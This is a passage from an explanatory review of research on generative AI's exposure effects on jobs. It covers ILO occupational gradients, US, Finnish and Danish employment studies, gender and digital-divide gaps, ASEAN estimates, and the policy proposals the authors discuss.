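Critics dispute whether AI caused the decline. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupational group and state would claim unemployment benefits. They again measured exposure with the index by Eloundou and colleagues. For the more exposed groups, the chance of a claim began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched that November, and then levelled off.

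Frank and colleagues suggest that higher interest rates may explain much of the change. The US central bank began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Exposure after the launch appeared to have a large effect until they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. With that adjustment, it explained almost none of the remaining variation.

Unemployment claims miss many new graduates, who may not qualify for benefits, so the team also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap opened before late 2022.

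This is strong evidence that the decline began for some other reason, but it doesn't rule out a later contribution from AI. Interest rates were high for much of the time AI use was spreading, so the two effects are hard to separate. The claims data also cover only 22 broad occupational groups. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk for computer workers rose after ChatGPT's launch, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have played a part there. Brynjolfsson and co-authors controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm, which accounts for a general downturn at an employer but not for one that leads it to cut its most exposed occupations first.

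Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the US analysis with Finnish income records, which cover nearly all wages in the country. Their main dataset covered about 1.29 million private-sector workers a month and ran to September 2025. Employment of people aged 26 to 30 fell slightly, but by similar amounts in the most and least exposed occupations. After they controlled for shocks to individual firms, young people's employment had, if anything, grown more in exposed occupations. The results were much the same whether they ranked occupations by automating or by assistive uses of Claude. The share of employed Finns using generative AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, so the lack of an effect isn't simply due to people not using it.

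The Finnish study used the same two kinds of index as the US one, so the way they measured exposure doesn't explain why their results differ. Because Finland's occupational codes match ISCO-08 almost one to one, it would also be a good place to test the ILO gradients.

Danish research helps separate exposure from actual use. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of workers in 11 exposed occupations to administrative records. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen, Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations, but that workplaces' adoption of chatbots did not account for the fall. Merola and colleagues report that the Danish workers said they saved about 3% of their working hours, but that the researchers detected no effect on earnings or recorded hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

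If AI changes jobs without eliminating them, workers should notice their tasks changing. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) looked for such changes in a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, using a measure related to the index by Eloundou and colleagues. It compared similar occupations in countries with different levels of AI use and found no clear effect of AI use on whether workers reported losing or gaining tasks. Only 12% of workers used generative AI for their job at the time, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Henseke also cites Danish findings that about 8% of chatbot users had new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% where employers promoted it.

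According to Merola and colleagues, the clearest evidence of substitution comes from online freelance platforms, where demand for routine writing and translation fell as generative AI spread. Clients there often buy a single piece of work, so a freelancer may have no other tasks in the same job. This fits the argument that combining several tasks in one job protects workers, although Merola and colleagues caution that freelance markets may adjust faster than ordinary employment.

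## Who holds the exposed jobs, and what policies the authors propose

The ILO turns occupational categories into shares of employment by counting the people in each occupation. Where a country's labour force survey records jobs at the most detailed level of ISCO-08, the researchers simply add up the workers in all gradient 4 occupations, for example, and divide by total employment. Everyone in an occupation gets the same category, so a figure of 24% means that 24% of workers are in exposed occupations, not that AI could do 24% of the work.

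For the 2023 paper, the ILO researchers estimated employment in 189 countries but used the most detailed occupational data for only 59 of them. For the other 130, they used broader occupational groups and assumed that each group had the same mix of jobs as in countries at a similar income level. For example, a survey might show that 5% of workers are general and keyboard clerks without separating secretaries (gradient 3) from typists, data entry clerks and general office clerks (all gradient 4). If secretaries make up 40% of this group in similar countries, the researchers would count the other 60%, or 3% of all workers, in gradient 4.

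Only eight of the 59 countries were high-income, so the 2023 figures for rich countries depend heavily on the mix of jobs in those eight. In 2025 the team used the same method with newer data. According to an ILO explainer on eTrade for all, a UN-led website, survey data are available for more than 140 countries, though the level of detail still varies.

| Estimate | Women | Men | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
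| 2023, world: automation potential | – | – | 2.3% |
| 2023, world: augmentation potential | – | – | 13% |
| 2023, high-income countries: automation potential | 7.8% | 2.9% | – |
| 2025, world: gradient 4 | 4.7% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025, world: any gradient | – | – | 24% |
| 2025, high-income countries: gradient 4 | 9.6% | 3.5% | – |
| 2025, high-income countries: any gradient | 41% | 28% | 34% |
| 2025, low-income countries: any gradient | – | – | 11% |

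The figures for poor countries are the least certain. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues applied the 2025 scores to 135 countries and filled gaps by matching each country to others with similar jobs, income, internet use, region and population. They got 32% for high-income countries, close to the 34% in the table, but about 15% for low-income countries, compared with 11% in the table. Both estimates used the same scores, so they differ because of the employment data and how each team filled gaps.

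### Why the two years are not a trend

The share of jobs in the top category rose from 2.3% to 3.3%, but this doesn't show that AI put another 1% of the world's workers at risk. Scores for clerical work fell, but many clerical jobs stayed in the top category because their task scores had also moved closer together. The cut-off also became slightly looser, since a mean score of exactly 0.6 now qualifies. General office clerks, a large occupation, are right on that boundary. Because the published scores are rounded, readers can't tell whether these clerks would have qualified under the old rule.

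The total is harder to compare because the ILO has published two figures for the "big unknown", the 2023 label for jobs that fit neither category. The figure was 8.6% of world employment in the 2023 paper, but Gmyrek and colleagues gave the 2023 estimate as 16.2% in their 2025 paper. With the higher figure, the three 2023 groups add up to 31.5% of employment, so the 2025 total of 24% is a large fall, and Gmyrek and colleagues do describe their 2025 estimates as lower. With the original figure, the 2023 total is 23.9%, almost the same as in 2025.

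A change of definition may be part of the explanation. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024), a study of Latin America, describes the 2023 rule with a stricter cut-off for augmentation (0.6 instead of 0.5), which could have moved some jobs into the unknown group. But a stricter cut-off should also have reduced the share of jobs with augmentation potential, which the 2025 paper still gives as 13%. Until the ILO explains the difference, it is safer not to say that total exposure fell.

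### Why more women hold exposed jobs

The method gives men and women in the same occupation the same score, so the gap in exposure between them comes entirely from their different occupations. Eight of the 13 occupations in gradient 4 are clerical, and women do most clerical work in richer countries. Women make up about 40% of the world's workers but, by the ILO's figures, hold more than half of the jobs in gradient 4. In high-income countries, another 14.4% of women work in gradient 3, which includes secretaries, receptionists and bank tellers. The gap is smaller in poorer countries because fewer people of either sex hold these jobs there.

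In a March 2026 brief, *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work*, the ILO adds that women are underrepresented in technology and science. It found women more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it analysed, according to the Manila Bulletin (2026). The brief's most quoted figures are that 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones, and that 16% of female-dominated occupations and 3% of male-dominated ones are in the most exposed categories. An ILO article presents the 29% and 16% as shares of women's and men's jobs, but these are different measures because many women work in mixed or male-dominated occupations. The 2025 paper's employment shares better show how many women and men hold exposed jobs.

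The gender gap also depends on which technology a study measures. The OECD's *Algorithm and Eve* reports that women and men are about equally exposed to AI overall. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, found that female-dominated occupations are more exposed to language models, while male-dominated occupations are more exposed to AI defined more broadly. This difference would reconcile the OECD's result with the ILO's, since the ILO's studies cover only generative AI.

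Exposure scores also leave out differences between women and men in the same occupation, several of which Seo and Chung describe in *When AI Met Gender*, a 2026 report from King's College London. Women use generative AI less, partly because they rate their own competence lower and partly because unpaid care leaves them less time to learn. In one study, British evaluators who saw identical CVs written with AI support were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's. Women are also more likely to have part-time, fixed-term or low-paid jobs, which employers tend to cut first, yet a temporary secretary has the same exposure score as a permanent one.

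Seo and Chung also argue that employers and developers decide which work is worth automating and tend to see "supporting" roles as easier to replace than they are. If so, clerical workers could lose their jobs to systems that do the work badly, and no measure of technical feasibility would predict it. The report is mainly a theoretical framework and doesn't estimate how much each of these factors matters. It also misstates the ILO's result, which is that female-dominated jobs are twice as likely to be exposed, as meaning they are twice as likely to be replaced.

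US data suggest that the link between AI exposure and employment depends heavily on education. *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026) compares employment in 2017–19 with the period from January 2023 to June 2026. Among women with a high-school education or less, a one-point rise in AI exposure was associated with a 9.5% fall in employment, while for men with the same education it was associated with an 8.8% rise. Among people with a four-year degree, the associated change was close to zero for both sexes. The ILO's shares by sex can't show this pattern because they don't separate workers by education. But Adkins's results are correlations, and the comparison spans the pandemic, which changed the job market for reasons unrelated to AI.

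### The digital divide

Two later ILO studies with World Bank economists examined whether poor countries' low exposure protects them, and whether workers there could benefit from AI if their jobs allowed it.

The first, *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, covered Latin America and the Caribbean and used the 2023 scores. It estimated that generative AI could affect 30% to 40% of employment there. Between 2% and 5% of jobs had automation potential, 8% to 12% had augmentation potential, and 14% to 21% fell into the "big unknown", the largest group. Exposed workers were more likely to live in cities, have more education and higher incomes, and work in the formal sector.

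Gmyrek and colleagues then estimated who uses a computer at work. Household surveys in the region don't generally cover this, so the team used an international survey of adult skills to work out how computer use varies with occupation and personal characteristics, then applied the pattern to about 900,000 survey responses from 16 countries. Nearly half of the jobs with augmentation potential lacked the necessary technology. These jobs account for about 6.2% of employment among both women and men.

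*Disruption without Dividend?* extended the analysis to 49 countries with 43% of the world's workers and used the 2025 gradients. It treated gradients 1 and 2 as jobs that AI is more likely to augment. These countries have 441.8 million such jobs, and in 66.9 million of them, or 15%, the worker has no internet access. Only 4.3% of shop sales assistants in Guinea-Bissau are online, compared with nearly all of those in Poland. In Mali, 12% of workers have exposed jobs but only a tenth of them have internet access, so about 1.2% of the workforce could use generative AI in an exposed job.

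The Latin American study measured computer use at work, while the global one measured internet access in daily life, a much easier test to pass, so the fall from "nearly half" to 15% doesn't show that the divide is closing. Someone with a phone at home may still have no way to use AI on the job. The global study also had little data for many of the poorest countries and none for China, and Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap in low-income countries is probably larger.

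Workers in gradients 3 and 4 are much more likely to be online. Among people with higher education in low-income countries, 13.2% work in those gradients, and 72% of them are online. The researchers conclude that poor countries could lose jobs before they see the productivity gains. This is possible, but a worker's internet connection is weak evidence of how soon an employer will automate the job. The timing depends more on the employer's own systems and on whether AI costs less than the worker, which is less likely where wages are low, as they are in these countries.

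Poor countries can also lose work when customers abroad adopt AI. *Disruption without Dividend?* cites research by Betai and Chen on a large online labour marketplace, where most demand comes from rich countries and many workers live in poorer ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39% and the value of contracts by 48%. These declines are more direct evidence of disruption than internet access is, but they cover only work that can be delivered online.

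The study also warns of a "white-collar bypass". In today's rich countries, office jobs gave many women and young people a way into stable, better-paid work. If AI does much of the office work, poorer countries may never create those jobs in large numbers. An exposure index can't measure that loss because it counts only jobs that already exist. A country with few clerks today will have a low score even if, without AI, its employers would have hired millions of them over the next 20 years.

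Differences in what people do at work suggest the opposite. When the researchers adjusted exposure for the tasks that workers report, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking while Japan and Singapore rose. They take this as evidence that standard scores overstate exposure in poorer countries. But many people surveyed in poorer countries skipped questions about their tasks (the average non-response rate for questions about reading was 38%), so the researchers estimated most task measures from computer use. The adjustment therefore partly reflects how many people use computers. An earlier study found that the estimated measures correlate strongly with the answers people did give, which supports the direction of the result more than its exact size.

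### Southeast Asia

The ILO (2026) published estimates for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in July. People Matters' *Nearly 80 million ASEAN workers exposed to GenAI* reports that 22.9% of the region's workers have exposed jobs and 3.3% are at the highest exposure level, both close to the world averages. Bernama's *AI May Affect Nearly 80 Million Workers In The ASEAN Region* reports exposure of 28.1% in the Philippines, which has many service and IT jobs, and between 20% and 22% in Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand.

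Women in the region are more than twice as likely as men to work in highly exposed occupations, but workers aged 15 to 24 are about as exposed as older adults. The exposure figures therefore support Eco-Business' headline, *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean*, for women but not for young workers.

Employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing, and the ILO found no widespread disruption. But the brief also reports that office and administrative workers had made little use of generative AI. Until more of them use it, growing employment can't show whether these jobs would survive its adoption.

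### The policy proposals

The 2023 paper proposed measures for workers who might lose their jobs, for those whose jobs might change, and for countries without the infrastructure to use AI. In 2025, Gmyrek and colleagues again called for social dialogue, the ILO's term for consultation and negotiation among governments, employers and workers. The employment estimates support some of these proposals much more strongly than others.

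**Consultation before dismissals.** The 2023 paper cites the ILO's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982 (No. 158), which requires employers planning dismissals for economic or technological reasons to inform workers' representatives in good time and consult them on how to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects. The convention doesn't forbid dismissals and binds only countries that have ratified it. The ILO brings together governments, employers and unions, and would recommend consultation whatever caused the job losses. The exposure estimates can show where consultation may be needed first, such as in clerical departments, but they don't measure whether consultation saves jobs.

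The estimates can help target training and income support by identifying occupations and groups of workers that may need it, especially women in clerical jobs in high-income countries. They don't show how many people will need support or which training works. According to the 2025 paper, policy will largely decide whether employers retrain current staff in software and other digital occupations or replace them with younger specialists. Low-income countries have fewer exposed workers, but also less money and weaker institutions to support them. For ASEAN, the ILO's text on eTrade for all also proposes employment services, career support and better labour market data.

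**Investment in care work.** Public spending on care could create jobs for women at a time when clerical work may decline. The index partly supports this argument, because care occupations have low exposure scores, averaging 0.25 for both nurses and home-based care workers and 0.24 for teachers' aides. But care jobs aren't necessarily good replacements for office jobs. Seo and Chung point out that society undervalues care work, and a bookkeeper who becomes a care worker may earn less. The case for investment therefore depends mainly on the need for care and on whether governments will pay for decent jobs, not on exposure scores.

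Gmyrek and colleagues propose giving workers a say in how AI is introduced. They argue that workers know their jobs best and can help to design and adapt the technology, which benefits both working conditions and productivity. Most exposed jobs are in gradients 1 to 3, where people would still do some of the tasks, so the effect on workers depends heavily on how employers reorganise the work. The proposal is therefore relevant to many more people than the 3.3% in gradient 4. The index doesn't measure whether consultation leads to better jobs.

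**Rules on algorithmic management.** Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. The proposed rules have almost no connection to the exposure estimates, which measure whether AI could do a worker's tasks, not whether it could supervise the worker. Lorry drivers, for example, have only minimal exposure, but an employer can still use software to set their routes and track their stops. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* cites research by Doellgast and co-authors suggesting that AI brings smaller productivity gains when employers use it mainly for control. The proposal is based on evidence of this kind and on the ILO's concern for working conditions.

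The proposal on digital infrastructure has the most direct support from the ILO's figures, because the two later studies estimate how many workers could benefit from AI but lack a computer at work or an internet connection. Providing these would still leave other obstacles, including skills and cost. According to the Latin American study, a basic licence for ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot cost $20 to $30 per user per month in 2024, which was too much for many of the region's small informal businesses.
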